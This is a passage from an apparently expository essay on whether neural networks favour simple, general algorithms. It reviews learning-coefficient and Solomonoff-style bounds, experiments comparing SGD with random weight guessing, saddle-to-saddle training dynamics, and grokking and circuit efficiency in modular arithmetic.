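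A network that uses all its capacity may use some of it to store individual facts rather than general algorithms. Suppose storing a fact raises λ by 2 and reduces the loss by 5 units each time the fact comes up. With a million examples, the penalty for storing it is 2 × ln(1,000,000) ≈ 27.6, so storing it is worthwhile if the fact comes up at least six times. The formula counts a reduction in loss the same way whether it comes from a stored fact or a general rule.

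The Pythia results are limited but consistent with this picture. In all but the smallest models, the estimated λ rose smoothly during training, as one would expect if the text still contained something worth learning. But λ can rise because a model learns new rules or because it stores facts, and the estimates are too unrealistic in size to show how close any model came to using its full capacity.

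The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained by SGD on random labels memorised them almost perfectly. On average, no code compresses random labels, so a Bayesian learner would need at least as many bits to store them as it would save by doing so. Ordinary training can evidently use capacity that a Bayesian learner would leave free, so we cannot determine from the prior alone how much of a trained network is in use.

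Unused capacity can also be hard to see. In network A, nine units have weights of zero, so an engineer could delete them without changing the output. But the network would compute the same function if each of the ten units multiplied by 0.2. This version has the same λ of 1/2, and deleting any one unit leaves a network that multiplies by 1.8. Nine units are still superfluous, because one unit could double the input by itself, but deleting units one at a time would not reveal this. Random weights that happen to double the input will almost always be spread across the units in this way, since exact zeros are very unlikely. So a simplicity prior predicts that a smaller network could compute the same function, but not that the trained network will contain unused units.

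### How close a network comes to Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction is Bayesian learning over all possible programs, where each extra bit of length halves a program's prior probability. No computer can carry it out, but it is interesting as a standard because its error is bounded. If a program of K bits generated the data, the learner's total error, beyond what is due to chance, never exceeds K bits, however many predictions it makes.

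Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derived a similar bound for networks. Choose any setting of the weights that predicts well. Let 2^(−C) be the share of all settings whose predictions match it to within ε bits on every possible input. Over N predictions, a Bayesian learner's total error is then at most

C + Nε + the total error of the chosen setting

This is because the learner averages the predictions of all settings, and a share 2^(−C) of them nearly agree with the good one. Apart from the tolerance ε, the learner therefore gives the true answers at least 2^(−C) times the probability that the good setting gives them. If C is 1,000, the learner is at most 1,000 bits plus Nε behind the good setting after N predictions, and the 1,000 bits do not grow with N.

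The proof assumes a uniform prior over a bounded range of weights, but other priors, such as a bell curve, also work. Unlike the main theorems of singular learning theory, it doesn't assume that all examples are drawn independently from one distribution, so it also covers inputs unlike the training data. In exchange, C requires agreement on every possible input, while λ depends only on the average loss over the training distribution. The most demanding assumption is that the learner averages over all weight settings, which nobody does when training a large network.

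The bound is only informative if C is small for the functions we care about. To compare networks with programs, Bushnaq limits the programs to a fixed running time and memory, which excludes cases like the billion rounds of scrambling. He then asks whether each kind of learner can match the other up to a constant. He guesses that time-limited programs can match networks, because a program can simulate a network. Network designs in general probably can't match time-limited programs. Designs that can simulate a time-limited computer, such as transformers that write out intermediate steps, may be able to, but he couldn't prove it because unused weights interfere with the computation unless something neutralises them. His attempts at a proof kept multiplying the program length by a factor above 1. A factor of 1.5 would lower the prior probability of a 1,000-bit program from 2^(−1000) to 2^(−1500).

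Unlike the 20-bit machine, which can ignore its spare bits, a network may have to use some weights to cancel the effects of others. Those cancelling weights are not free to vary, although an engineer could remove them together with the weights they cancel.

Troiani and Murfet (2026) later proved the easier direction in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*. They construct a single program that imitates Bayesian learning on any model whose probabilities are computable and never too close to zero. Solomonoff's mixture contains this program, so the mixture's total log loss on the data is at most about nL + λ log n, plus a constant for describing the model. This inequality relates program length to the learning coefficient λ, but it is only an upper bound on Solomonoff's loss. It shows that Solomonoff induction does nearly as well as a Bayesian neural network or better, but not how much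 worse the network may do.

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) shows that feeding random bits through one random network after another can approximate Solomonoff's distribution. The networks come from a suitably chosen class of recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. They can stay small, but the number of passes and the permitted length of the strings must grow without limit. The result does not apply to an ordinary network, because it makes only one pass through a fixed number of layers.

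Some people go further and describe ordinary deep learning as a form of Solomonoff induction that takes far less computation. On this view, settings of the weights correspond to programs, simple functions take up exponentially more of the weight space, and gradient descent finds one of them. Critics reply that gradient descent doesn't search the whole space, because it can only reach solutions through small improvements from its starting point. If the labels are the parity of some hidden subset of the input bits, a little linear algebra identifies the subset, but finding it by gradient descent is hard because partly right guesses give almost no signal. No one has shown that a truly Bayesian network would generalise as well as networks trained in the usual way, either. These objections undermine the step from Bushnaq's theorem to trained networks, but not the theorem itself, which is about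 Bayesian learning.

Hebbar's toy model in *infinite width mlps as an ensemble prior* shows how far a network can be from Solomonoff induction. With the standard initial weights, all infinitely wide layers except the last receive infinitely small updates. Training then finds the best weighted sum of fixed random features, which are the outputs of the last hidden units before training. Suppose a tiny share p of these features already gives the right answer on all n training examples, and the rest give random answers. A person would use only the perfect features.

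Gradient descent instead finds the weighted sum with the smallest norm, which gives each feature a weight proportional to its agreement with the labels. The agreement is n for a perfect feature and typically about √n for a random one. A feature's contribution is its weight times its agreement, so a perfect feature contributes n² and a random one about n. The perfect features outweigh the rest only if pn is greater than 1 − p, so n must be about 1/p or more. If p is 2^(−C), where C is the complexity of the perfect feature, the network needs about 2^C examples, whereas Solomonoff induction needs a number roughly proportional to the program's length. A trillion examples would be enough for the network to learn features of about 40 bits.

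The solution with the smallest norm is smooth, but it blends a vast number of mediocre features and would take a very large circuit to compute. In this model, a preference for a small norm therefore leads away from compact algorithms, contrary to premise 3. Hebbar acknowledges that dividing features into perfect and random is a drastic simplification, that the link between p and complexity is a definition rather than a finding, and that different initial weights or a different penalty would probably remove the problem. *generalization and infinite width* makes the related point that a single design has several infinite-width limits, depending on how the prior over weights changes as the layers widen, and that these limits generalise differently.

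## What gradient descent adds to the prior

The learning coefficient and Bushnaq's bound describe a Bayesian learner, whereas SGD follows a single path from one random setting of the weights. We can check whether this difference matters by comparing two ways of obtaining a network that fits a training set S.

There are two ways to sample networks that fit a training set S. The first is to draw random weights repeatedly and keep only the networks that get every example in S right. Let P_B(f|S) be the share of these networks that compute the function f. It follows from the prior P(f), because functions that make a mistake on S drop out and the others keep their relative odds. The second is to train many networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each from fresh random weights, until they fit S. Let P_SGD(f|S) be the share of these that compute f. If the two shares agree for every f, gradient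 descent is only a fast way of sampling functions that fit S from the prior. Otherwise, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) also affects which functions are found.

### A million trained networks

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, estimated both shares on several small tasks. In the main one, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones using 10,000 training images. They defined the network's function as the labels it gave to 100 test images, so 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions fit the training set.

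To estimate P_SGD, they trained a million networks, stopped each as soon as it classified all the training images correctly, and counted how often each string of 100 labels came up. To estimate P_B, they took a million samples from the formula for infinitely wide networks, because randomly drawn weights practically never classify 10,000 images correctly.

The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods. The two estimates of a function's probability typically differed by less than a factor of ten, whereas the average function has a probability of about 10^−30. Results were similar for convolutional networks trained on pictures of clothing, a recurrent network trained on film reviews, and several variants of SGD. The two methods agreed more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

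It was much weaker when the experimenters randomised a fifth of the training labels:

| Training labels | Average error of sampled functions | Average error of trained networks | Share of trained networks whose function also appeared in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| All true | 1.61% | 1.88% | 97.7% |
| 20% random | 5.80% | 13.4% | 24.3% |

The test with random labels used only 50 test images, which should have made it easier for the two methods to find the same functions, so the drop is more striking. Mingard and colleagues explain the drop by describing the loss as a landscape of basins. With true labels, some basins are larger than others by many orders of magnitude, and almost any downhill search will end in one of the large ones. Random labels make the sizes less unequal, so the route a search takes has more effect on where it ends.

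Even with true labels, agreement within a factor of ten allows differences that matter in practice. With Adam, a popular variant of SGD, the average error was 1.13% when each weight change used 32 examples and 2.67% when it used 512. Making each change four times as large reduced the error with 512 examples to 2.14%.

The comparison also depends on the infinite-width formula. Peleg and Hein (2024) object in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that this formula does not apply to practical networks. The comparison may also be more favourable in very wide networks, where training can fit the data while hardly changing the hidden features, as in Hebbar's toy model, so SGD has less opportunity to depart from the prior.

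The agreement between SGD and random sampling also does not show by itself that the prior favours simple functions. *A brief note on simplicity bias* points out that one can also argue from SGD to random sampling. If SGD is biased towards simplicity and random sampling yields roughly the same functions, then random sampling must be biased towards simplicity too.

### Training by guessing

With a tiny training set, the formula is unnecessary because a computer can keep drawing random weights until some of them fit. Coin flips, for example, label 16 images correctly once in 2^16, or 65,536, attempts on average. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) applied this method, which they called guess-and-check, to 16 handwritten digits from two classes. They used LeNet, an early convolutional network, at different widths. The guessed networks classified new digits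 about as well as networks trained with SGD.

They also trained networks on up to 1,000 examples with optimisers that never compute a gradient, such as Pattern Search, which tries changes to the weights and keeps those that help. These optimisers also came close to SGD's test accuracy when there were few examples. But Pattern Search still improves the weights in a series of small steps, so only the guessing experiment removes the effect of the optimiser's path.

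Peleg and Hein repeated that experiment with 2,000 LeNets, 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and several ways of choosing the initial weights. When they drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, guessed networks averaged 82.8% accuracy on new digits and SGD averaged 83.6%. With the smaller standard initial weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guessing did not improve, because multiplying all the weights of a layer by a positive number does not change which class this network predicts.

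The large initial weights had made SGD less effective. They make the outputs large, so the loss is already close to zero once the network classifies every example correctly. The gradient then almost vanishes, and training stops with some examples barely on the right side of the boundary between the classes. With smaller weights, SGD keeps pushing the boundary away from the examples. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed weights that already fitted all 16 images, and SGD improved the test accuracy in almost every case.

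Differences in training time and data help to reconcile Peleg and Hein's result with the million networks trained by Mingard and colleagues. Mingard and colleagues stopped training at the first perfect fit, whereas Peleg and Hein continued for 60 passes through the data. Mingard and colleagues also used 10,000 images, which rule out most poor functions whichever method selects the network. Peleg and Hein's sixteen images rule out far fewer, so the optimiser's own bias has more effect on which function the network learns.

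Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks, with up to 32 training images. SGD generalised better in wider networks. At every width, guessed networks did about equally well and random weights fitted the training set equally often, so the benefit of width came from SGD. Chiang and colleagues had concluded that guessed networks also improve with width, but they compared networks at equal loss after dividing the outputs by a measure of weight size. Dividing instead by a measure based on how fast the output changes with the input reversed the trend.

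Adding layers made guessed networks worse and either hurt SGD-trained networks or made no difference to them, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture. Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth is harmful in general, and larger datasets often favour deeper networks.

In another test, the narrowest network did well after training on 400 images. Weights that generalise well therefore exist even in this small network, but SGD does not find them from a handful of examples. Peleg and Hein ask whether the trend towards larger networks is partly an artefact of the optimisers in use.

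The architecture matters for guessing as well. *Neural Redshift* reports that guess-and-check still works with a different loss function, but not when a standard network is replaced by one designed to have no bias towards simple functions.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved that guessing can generalise in deep ReLU networks with continuous weights. Their learner picks at random among all the weight settings that fit n examples in a network with D layers of W units. If a smaller network, with d layers of w units, computes the true function, then the learner's chance of error on a new case is at most about

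wdWD/n

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. This works because the large network can contain the small one in a vast number of ways. The w units that do the work must more or less ignore the other units in their layer, which fixes about wW weights per layer, but most of the remaining weights can vary freely. The extra factor d allows for small errors in the weights, which can grow from layer to layer.

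For example, take W = 1,000 and D = 10, which makes about 9 million weights, and a small network with w = 10 and d = 3. The expression is then 300,000/n, so the guarantee begins to be useful at some multiple of 300,000 examples, far fewer than a count of all the weights would suggest. The guarantee still gets worse as the network gets wider, especially when some labels are wrong. If a share ε of the labels is corrupted, the bound is about Wε, so at W = 1,000 it guarantees nothing once one label in a thousand is wrong.

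### Learning one effective unit at a time

Guess-and-check shows what the prior can do without gradient descent, while other work examines the path gradient descent takes during training. When the initial weights are small, the loss often stays level for a long time, drops quickly, and levels off again. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) attributes these stages to saddles, which are points where the slope is zero but the loss falls away in some directions, like the top of a mountain pass.

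A network with 100 hidden units can reproduce the best possible network with one hidden unit by copying that unit and setting the weights of the other 99 to zero. Zhang, Saxe and Latham prove that the slope of the loss is still zero at this point, which is usually a saddle if more units could reduce the loss. The same construction works for the best network with two units, three units and so on, so a wide network has a series of saddles that correspond to narrower networks.

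The paths between them rely on relations that gradient descent preserves. Two units with identical weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical. If the weights of two ReLU units are proportional, they stay proportional, and if a unit's weights are all zero, they stay zero. A narrower network could compute the same function as a network in any of these states.

Randomly chosen weights do not satisfy these relations exactly, but training can bring them close. In a two-layer linear network with tiny initial weights, each pattern in the weights grows exponentially, at a rate s set by how strongly the corresponding pattern in the inputs correlates with the answers. If the weights start at size ε and the two fastest rates are s1 and s2, then by the time the fastest pattern reaches a size of about 1, the next has reached only

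ε^(1 − s2/s1)

With ε at one ten-thousandth and s2 half of s1, this is one hundredth. By then all the units have lined up with a single pattern, and the network behaves as if it had one unit. It approaches the best one-unit solution, a saddle point where the loss levels off because the slope is nearly zero. The next pattern keeps growing and eventually carries the network away from the saddle towards the best two-unit solution.

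"Simple" here means expressible with few hidden units, which is closer to circuit size than to program length. A linear network is simple if its overall mapping has low rank, meaning that it uses few independent patterns. A ReLU network is simple if its function has few kinks, a convolutional network if it uses few filters, and an attention-based model if it uses few attention heads (the parts that look up information elsewhere in the input).

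The number of effective units can be much smaller than the number of active ones. When the stages come from differences in the data, many units end up doing the same thing, as in the version of network A where ten units each multiply by 0.2. When the stages come from differences between the initial weights, a few units grow large and the rest stay near zero, so the idle ones would be much easier to find.

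The results about saddles and preserved relations cover many architectures, but the argument that training follows these paths is partly heuristic. Zhang, Saxe and Latham work it out only for two-layer networks whose units are linear or quadratic in their weights. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) extends part of it by showing that the best direction for leaving the initial saddle has one dominant pattern in the deeper layers. This pattern is stronger than any other by a factor of at least the fourth root of the layer's number, which means at least two at layer 16. With larger initial weights, the same architectures can learn smoothly, without stages.

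### A preference for small rewarded steps

*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a blog post from a 2023 research programme, argues that a learner that adds one piece at a time may miss a simpler solution that only works as a whole. Suppose one algorithm needs 20 parameters to be right before the loss improves, while another of the same complexity has two parts that need 10 each and reduce the loss separately. If each parameter has an even chance of being right, guessing all 20 together takes about a million attempts, but guessing 10 and then another 10 takes about 2,000.

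SGD follows gradients instead of guessing, but it too needs partial progress toward a solution to lower the loss. The post therefore predicts that networks will tend to learn bundles of shallow heuristics instead of simpler algorithms that they cannot learn in parts. In its main experiment, each image combined a handwritten digit with a pattern, and either one was enough to determine the label. The network learned to recognize both at comparable rates.

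A network that has learned one method can still gain from learning the other. Suppose each method classifies 90% of the images with certainty and picks at random among ten classes on the rest. If their hard cases are unrelated, both methods fail on only 1% of the images, and the loss with both is about a tenth of the loss with either alone.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found nearly the opposite when features differed in difficulty. When a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly, the networks used only the simple one. Their predictions stayed perfect when the complex features were scrambled but fell to chance when the simple feature was. The idea of small rewarded steps is consistent with both findings. Once an easy feature has brought the loss close to zero, learning another can reduce it only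 slightly, but when digits and patterns were about equally hard, learning either one left some loss that learning the other could reduce.

A purely greedy search doesn't explain everything, though. In the post's experiments on a network that learned modular addition (adding numbers as on a clock face), circuits often formed in pairs or triples, although one would expect them to form separately. Parameter counts are also only a rough guide to how hard a circuit is to learn, according to the post.

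### Short programs that gradient descent misses

We can work out how faint a signal gradient descent receives when the target is the parity of a hidden subset of input bits. If the answers are coded as +1 and −1, the hidden subset affects the gradient for a given weight only through the correlation between the answers and a quantity g that depends on the input and the current weights. Different parities are uncorrelated over random inputs, so the squares of their correlations with g add up to at most 1. With N possible subsets, the average square is therefore at most 1/N.

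There are about 10^29 ways to choose 50 bits out of 100. The correlation that identifies the right subset is so small that distinguishing it from zero takes on the order of 10^29 examples, and each training step therefore gives almost no information about the subset. A learner that considered only parities would need little more than 100 examples. If the subset has only three bits, there are 161,700 possibilities, and a few hundred thousand examples can reveal a useful signal.

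Pseudorandom functions are harder still to learn. A pseudorandom function is a short program with a secret key of, say, 128 bits. Without the key, no feasible computation can distinguish its outputs from coin flips. The program needs only a modest circuit, so a suitable network can compute it with the key stored in its weights. But on the standard assumption that pseudorandom functions exist, gradient descent cannot learn to predict the outputs better than chance in a feasible time, because that would distinguish them from coin flips.

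A true Bayesian learner would learn the function. If a share 2^(−C) of all weight settings computes it, Bushnaq's bound limits the learner's total error to about C bits. Each yes-or-no answer predicted no better than chance adds one bit of error, so the learner can remain at chance for at most about C examples. Gradient descent would still be at chance after any feasible number of examples. The close match between P_SGD and P_B on handwritten digits therefore depends on the kind of task and does not hold for training in general.

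### Dividing premise 2 between architecture and optimiser

The experiment with 16 digits most clearly separates the architecture's contribution from the optimiser's. Chance would give an error of 50%. The architecture accounts for the drop to about 17% with guessed weights, and properly initialised SGD reduced the error further to about 4%. With 10,000 images, the optimiser's contribution was much harder to see.

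The bias towards simple functions in premise 2 therefore combines a bias towards functions that many weight settings compute with a bias towards functions that training can reach through steps that reduce the loss. On ordinary images, the two biases mostly favour the same functions. But neither is a bias towards short programs as such, and SGD may well produce a collection of useful heuristics rather than a shorter algorithm that reduces the loss only when complete. This weakens the step from premise 2 to the compact general algorithms of premise 3.

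The measurements cover only small networks. Peleg and Hein's LeNets have tens of thousands of weights and were trained on at most a few dozen images in the comparisons with guessing. The plain network that Mingard and colleagues used has about 1.9 million weights, but they compared it with a formula instead of actual random draws. None of these comparisons involved a transformer, so they do not show how much of a large language model's preference for some functions over others comes from its architecture and how much from its training.

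## When a small network replaces stored cases with a rule

Premise 3 is about the algorithm inside a network. When a task has a limited number of possible questions, a complete table of answers gives the same outputs as a rule, so researchers have to look at the weights to tell which one a network uses. Networks trained on simple arithmetic are among the few in which researchers have worked out most of the computation.

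### What would count as an algorithm

Many researchers who study the insides of networks think of training as a search for a program that explains the data. On this view, a network has learned an algorithm if its weights combine many simple pieces, each acting on only a few inputs. Standard models of computation all have this form. A logic gate reads two or three bits, and a Turing machine reads one cell of its tape at a time. The limit on inputs is needed because a piece that could read the whole question at once might be a lookup table with one entry per question.

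Every network is trivially made of simple pieces, since it multiplies and adds in a fixed order whatever its weights are. The claim therefore has to be about the particular weights that training finds. A network's design is like the general grid of components on a programmable chip, and its weights are like the configuration that turns the grid into a specific circuit.

People who hold this view admit that no formal definition of a program exists for continuous weights. Programs are discrete, so replacing an addition with a subtraction gives a different program. But one can move a network's weights gradually from values that carry out one program to values that carry out another. The outputs change smoothly, with no natural point at which the first program stops. Singular learning theory may eventually help, because degeneracies such as units that never respond let a network behave like a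 smaller one. For now, researchers judge each case separately by writing down a procedure, looking for each of its steps in the weights, and checking that disrupting a step disrupts the answers.

### Addition on a circle

The best-studied case is modular addition, which works like addition on a clock face. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 70 + 60 is 17, because 130 is one full turn plus 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, so an experimenter can train a network on some of them and test it on all the rest.

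In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tasks of this kind. Some networks fitted their training examples while doing no better than chance on unseen examples. When training continued well past this point, their accuracy on the unseen examples rose to 100%. They call this delayed improvement "grokking". Smaller training sets required more training.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden units on 30% of the sums, or about 3,830. They used weight decay, the penalty on large weights, and computed every weight change from the whole training set. The network soon got all the training sums right, and after about 10,000 passes through the data it also got nearly all the others right.

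The network had learned to add numbers by using rotation. It represents a number n as an angle of k × n/113 of a full turn, for a few whole numbers k called frequencies. The network the researchers studied most closely used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With k = 14, the number 70 makes 14 × 70/113 = 8.67 turns. Whole turns don't change the angle, so 70 has an angle of 242°. The number 60 makes 7.43 turns, so its angle is 156°.

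The first weights in the network supply the sine and cosine of each angle. The attention heads and hidden units then combine them according to a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

For 242° and 156°, this gives 0.43 + 0.36 = 0.79, the cosine of 38°. The angles add up to 398°, or one full turn plus 38°, and 38° is the angle of 17.

Finally, the output weights give each possible answer c a score, the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. The score is 1 if the two angles coincide and lower otherwise. The network adds up the scores from the five frequencies. If all five counted equally, a few of the scores for 70 + 60 would be as follows, rounded to two places:

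| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

With frequency 14 alone, 25 would score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn come to nearly one full turn. Adding the scores from the other frequencies rules it out. Of the 112 wrong answers, 33 and 1 come closest, with a total of 2.59 each. The real network follows the same procedure but gives some frequencies more weight than others.

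To test this description, Nanda and colleagues examined the weights that turn hidden units into answers. These weights could combine more than a hundred independent patterns, but they use almost exactly ten, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. When they removed those frequencies from the network, accuracy fell to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance. Replacing the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines cut the loss on unseen sums by about 80%. Most hidden units also respond to a single frequency, so the circuit consists of simple pieces with few inputs.

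*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can solve the same task with an algorithm that doesn't depend on trigonometric identities.

The five frequencies also let researchers track the rule and the stored answers separately during training. Keeping only these frequencies shows how well the rule performs by itself, and removing them shows how well the network does without it. The rule improved steadily long before accuracy on unseen sums changed. Accuracy jumped later, while weight decay was removing the stored answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that until then, the stored answers had added so much noise that the rule performed badly.

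### Explanations for the switch

Once a network fits its training data, learning a rule can improve the fit only slightly, so training must favour the rule for some other reason. Pope attributes this to SGD, which he says favours circuits that serve many training examples. He argues that updates for other examples tend to weaken a circuit that stores a single sum, so narrow circuits merge step by step into more general ones. For example, a network learning modular multiplication might first learn ordinary multiplication, which gives the right answer whenever the product is smaller than the modulus.

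Rohin Shah had proposed a different explanation, and he defended it in the comments. He argued that a memorising circuit is so complicated that training may only get it to assign the right answer a probability of, say, 0.95. The network then changes more or less at random until it reaches the general rule, which can easily assign 0.99, and it switches to that rule quickly. Pope objected that the change was slow. In one of the runs by Power and colleagues, accuracy on unseen examples began to rise at about step 30,000 and levelled off only around step 800,000. Shah replied that the gradients are tiny once a network has memorised its examples, so even a direct switch takes many steps. He agreed that most networks probably do learn by merging narrow circuits, but he thought this produces smooth progress, and that grokking would occur only on tasks with no useful stage between memorising the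 examples and learning the full rule.

Shah suggested a test. If tiny gradients cause the delay, making each weight change 100 times larger once grokking has started should speed it up about 100 times. Tom Lieberum, another commenter, tried this on modular addition. A hundredfold increase ruined the network's accuracy, but a tenfold increase shortened the grokking stage from about 1,700 steps to 150. Shah called this relatively strong evidence for his view.

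Further experiments undermined this result. Lieberum noticed that his test set might have been too easy, because it could contain y + x when x + y was in the training set. On a task in which the order of the inputs matters, larger steps never helped. On modular division, fivefold steps worked very well from the start of training but destroyed the network's progress if he introduced them when grokking began. In Pope's runs, a fiftyfold increase sped up generalisation, while a tenfold increase prevented the network from generalising fully. Shah gave up the prediction. Pope had pointed out that faster learning wouldn't favour either explanation, so the experiments mostly removed an argument for Shah's explanation without supporting Pope's.

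The measurements by Nanda and colleagues are more useful here. They found that the rule grew for thousands of passes before accuracy changed, which fits a gradual process better than a chance discovery. But they saw one rule growing alongside the stored answers, not a series of mergers. Every weight change also used the whole training set, so no stored answer could fade while the network trained on other examples. Grokking therefore doesn't require the kind of forgetting that Pope describes, although he could still be right about support from many examples.

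Varma, Shah and colleagues later proposed an explanation based on weight decay in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023). They call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores from a small weight norm. A network that already gets every training example right can still lower its loss by raising the scores of the right answers, which makes it more confident. But higher scores require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. The total penalty is lowest when the most efficient circuit produces most of the score. If memorising is quick to learn but the rule is more efficient, the network memorises first and then gradually shifts its weight norm to the rule.

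They checked this reasoning with a simple simulation. It had two fixed tables, one with the right answer to every question and one that was right only on the training examples, and training adjusted how strongly each table contributed. Grokking appeared when the general table was more efficient but slower to learn. When the general table was less efficient, the simulation never generalised. When both tables were equally quick to learn, it generalised without delay.

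The theory also predicts that grokking depends on the amount of data. A rule can handle additional examples without changing, so its efficiency should stay constant, whereas storing more answers requires a larger weight norm. The rule should therefore become more efficient than memorising once the number of examples passes some critical value. Varma and colleagues measured the efficiency of both kinds of circuit and found this pattern.

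Three more predictions held up in their experiments. A network that has grokked should return to memorising if it continues training on a small enough part of its data, and test accuracy did collapse in this case, which they call "ungrokking". The size of the drop shouldn't depend on the strength of the weight decay, because that doesn't affect which circuit is more efficient. Some networks trained on close to the critical number of examples should end up with a mixture of both circuits, and one levelled off at 83% test accuracy.

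The number of examples each circuit handles doesn't easily explain ungrokking on its own. After the experimenters remove most of the data, the rule still handles every remaining example and each stored answer handles only one, yet the network goes back to using stored answers.

Efficiency is about weight norm, however, while premise 4 is about the number of weights. The toy network that doubles a number shows that the number of weights can change while the norm stays the same. If one unit does the doubling, its two weights can each be √2, and their squares add up to 4. If ten units each multiply by 0.2, each of the twenty weights can be √0.2, and the squares again add up to 4. Weight decay penalises both versions equally, so an efficient circuit may still involve every unit in the network.

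Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain the delay by the size of the weights, without referring to particular circuits. A network can fit its training data with weights of almost any size above some minimum, but it does well on new data only if the weights are of intermediate size. If they start out too large, the network fits the training data quickly and generalises only after they have shrunk. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks.

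Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression, which only multiplies each input by a number and adds up the results. A late jump in test accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has discovered an algorithm. For modular addition, the evidence for an algorithm comes from the circuit and from the experiments that disrupted it.

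### When networks generalise without memorising first

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested whether a network memorises its training set first whenever it has room to. They used modular division, where the modulus p was always prime and larger primes give more pairs of numbers. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the possible pairs, in most cases with ten random starts per size.

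They trained very small networks on random answers and estimated that this design can store about 0.785 bits per weight. For p = 113, storing each answer separately takes about 6.8 bits, so the 6,328 training examples need about 43,000 bits. A network with about 55,000 weights should have just enough room for them.

Song and Ye then compared how long memorising and generalising take. The memorisation time, T_mem, is the number of passes through the data, or epochs, that a network needs to get 99% of an equally large set of random answers right. The generalisation time is the number of epochs it needs to get 99% of the unseen divisions right. Memorisation time depended mainly on f, the share of the network's estimated capacity that the training set would fill:

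T_mem ≈ 12.07 · exp(11.11f)

This gives about 21 epochs at f = 0.05, about 190 at f = 0.25, and about 3,100 at f = 0.5. A larger network memorises the same data faster because the data fill less of its capacity.

The formula summarises measurements at values of f from 0.02 to 0.51 and isn't derived from theory. It also leaves out runs that hadn't finished after 5,000 epochs, so it underestimates training time for tightly packed networks. When the experimenters allowed more time, two runs at f = 0.49 took more than 10,000 epochs, although the formula gives about 2,700. Four runs at f = 0.56 and 0.60 still hadn't finished after 30,000. A network may therefore have enough capacity for a set of answers and still be unable to memorise it in a reasonable time.

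For a given prime, the results fell into three ranges of size:

- The smallest networks did badly on both the training examples and the unseen ones.
- Medium-sized networks generalised immediately, meaning that in at least one of the ten runs, accuracy on unseen divisions reached 98% no later than training accuracy reached 99%.
- In larger networks, all ten runs memorised first and generalised later.

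Many of the medium-sized networks had plenty of room to memorise. For p = 107, a network with about 137,000 weights had nearly three times the capacity needed to memorise the training answers, and at least one run still generalised immediately. Song and Ye's explanation is that networks of this size learn the rule faster than they memorise the answers. As networks get larger, memorisation time falls faster than generalisation time, until memorising comes first.

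They compared the size at which the two times cross with the size at which all ten runs began to grok. Over ten primes from 97 to 139, the two sizes rose together (rank correlation 0.988), although the first was typically 48% larger than the second. The comparison is partly circular, because the generalisation time and the delay come from the same training runs.

Whether a run generalised "immediately" also depends on how they scored it. They measured training accuracy with dropout on, which silences some units, and accuracy on unseen divisions with dropout off. When the answers were random, measuring training accuracy without dropout made memorisation appear two to fourteen times faster. Some runs with no recorded delay may therefore have fitted the training set slightly before they generalised.

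*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) proposes using a network's design, rather than its size, to avoid the memorising stage. If the design prevents the network from memorising without the circular representation, the network should learn the rule directly.

### A predicted limit near prime 168

A larger prime provides more examples, which in these experiments reduced the number of epochs needed to learn the rule and increased the number needed to memorise. Song and Ye fitted a second memorisation formula and a generalisation formula to the same ten primes, then extrapolated both to larger primes. According to these formulas, memorisation competes best with learning the rule when the data fill about 7% of a network's capacity. Smaller networks memorise more slowly because they have little spare capacity. In larger networks, memorisation barely speeds up any further, while learning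 the rule keeps getting faster.

According to the formulas, for primes above about 168, learning the rule is faster than memorising even when the data fill only 7% of a network's capacity, so networks of every size should sometimes generalise without a delay. This threshold could lie between 149 and 193, depending on the choice of primes. The 7% figure is an extrapolation, because the second memorisation formula was fitted only to networks that the data filled to 22% or more.

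The results at larger primes followed the general trend. At 193, 197 and 199, no network size they tested in the main comparison showed a delay in all ten runs. At 197, they tried eighteen sizes, from about 107,000 to 10 million weights. Of the 177 runs they could score, 146 had no delay and 31 had delays of one to six epochs. At 199, 157 runs had no delay and 30 had a delay.

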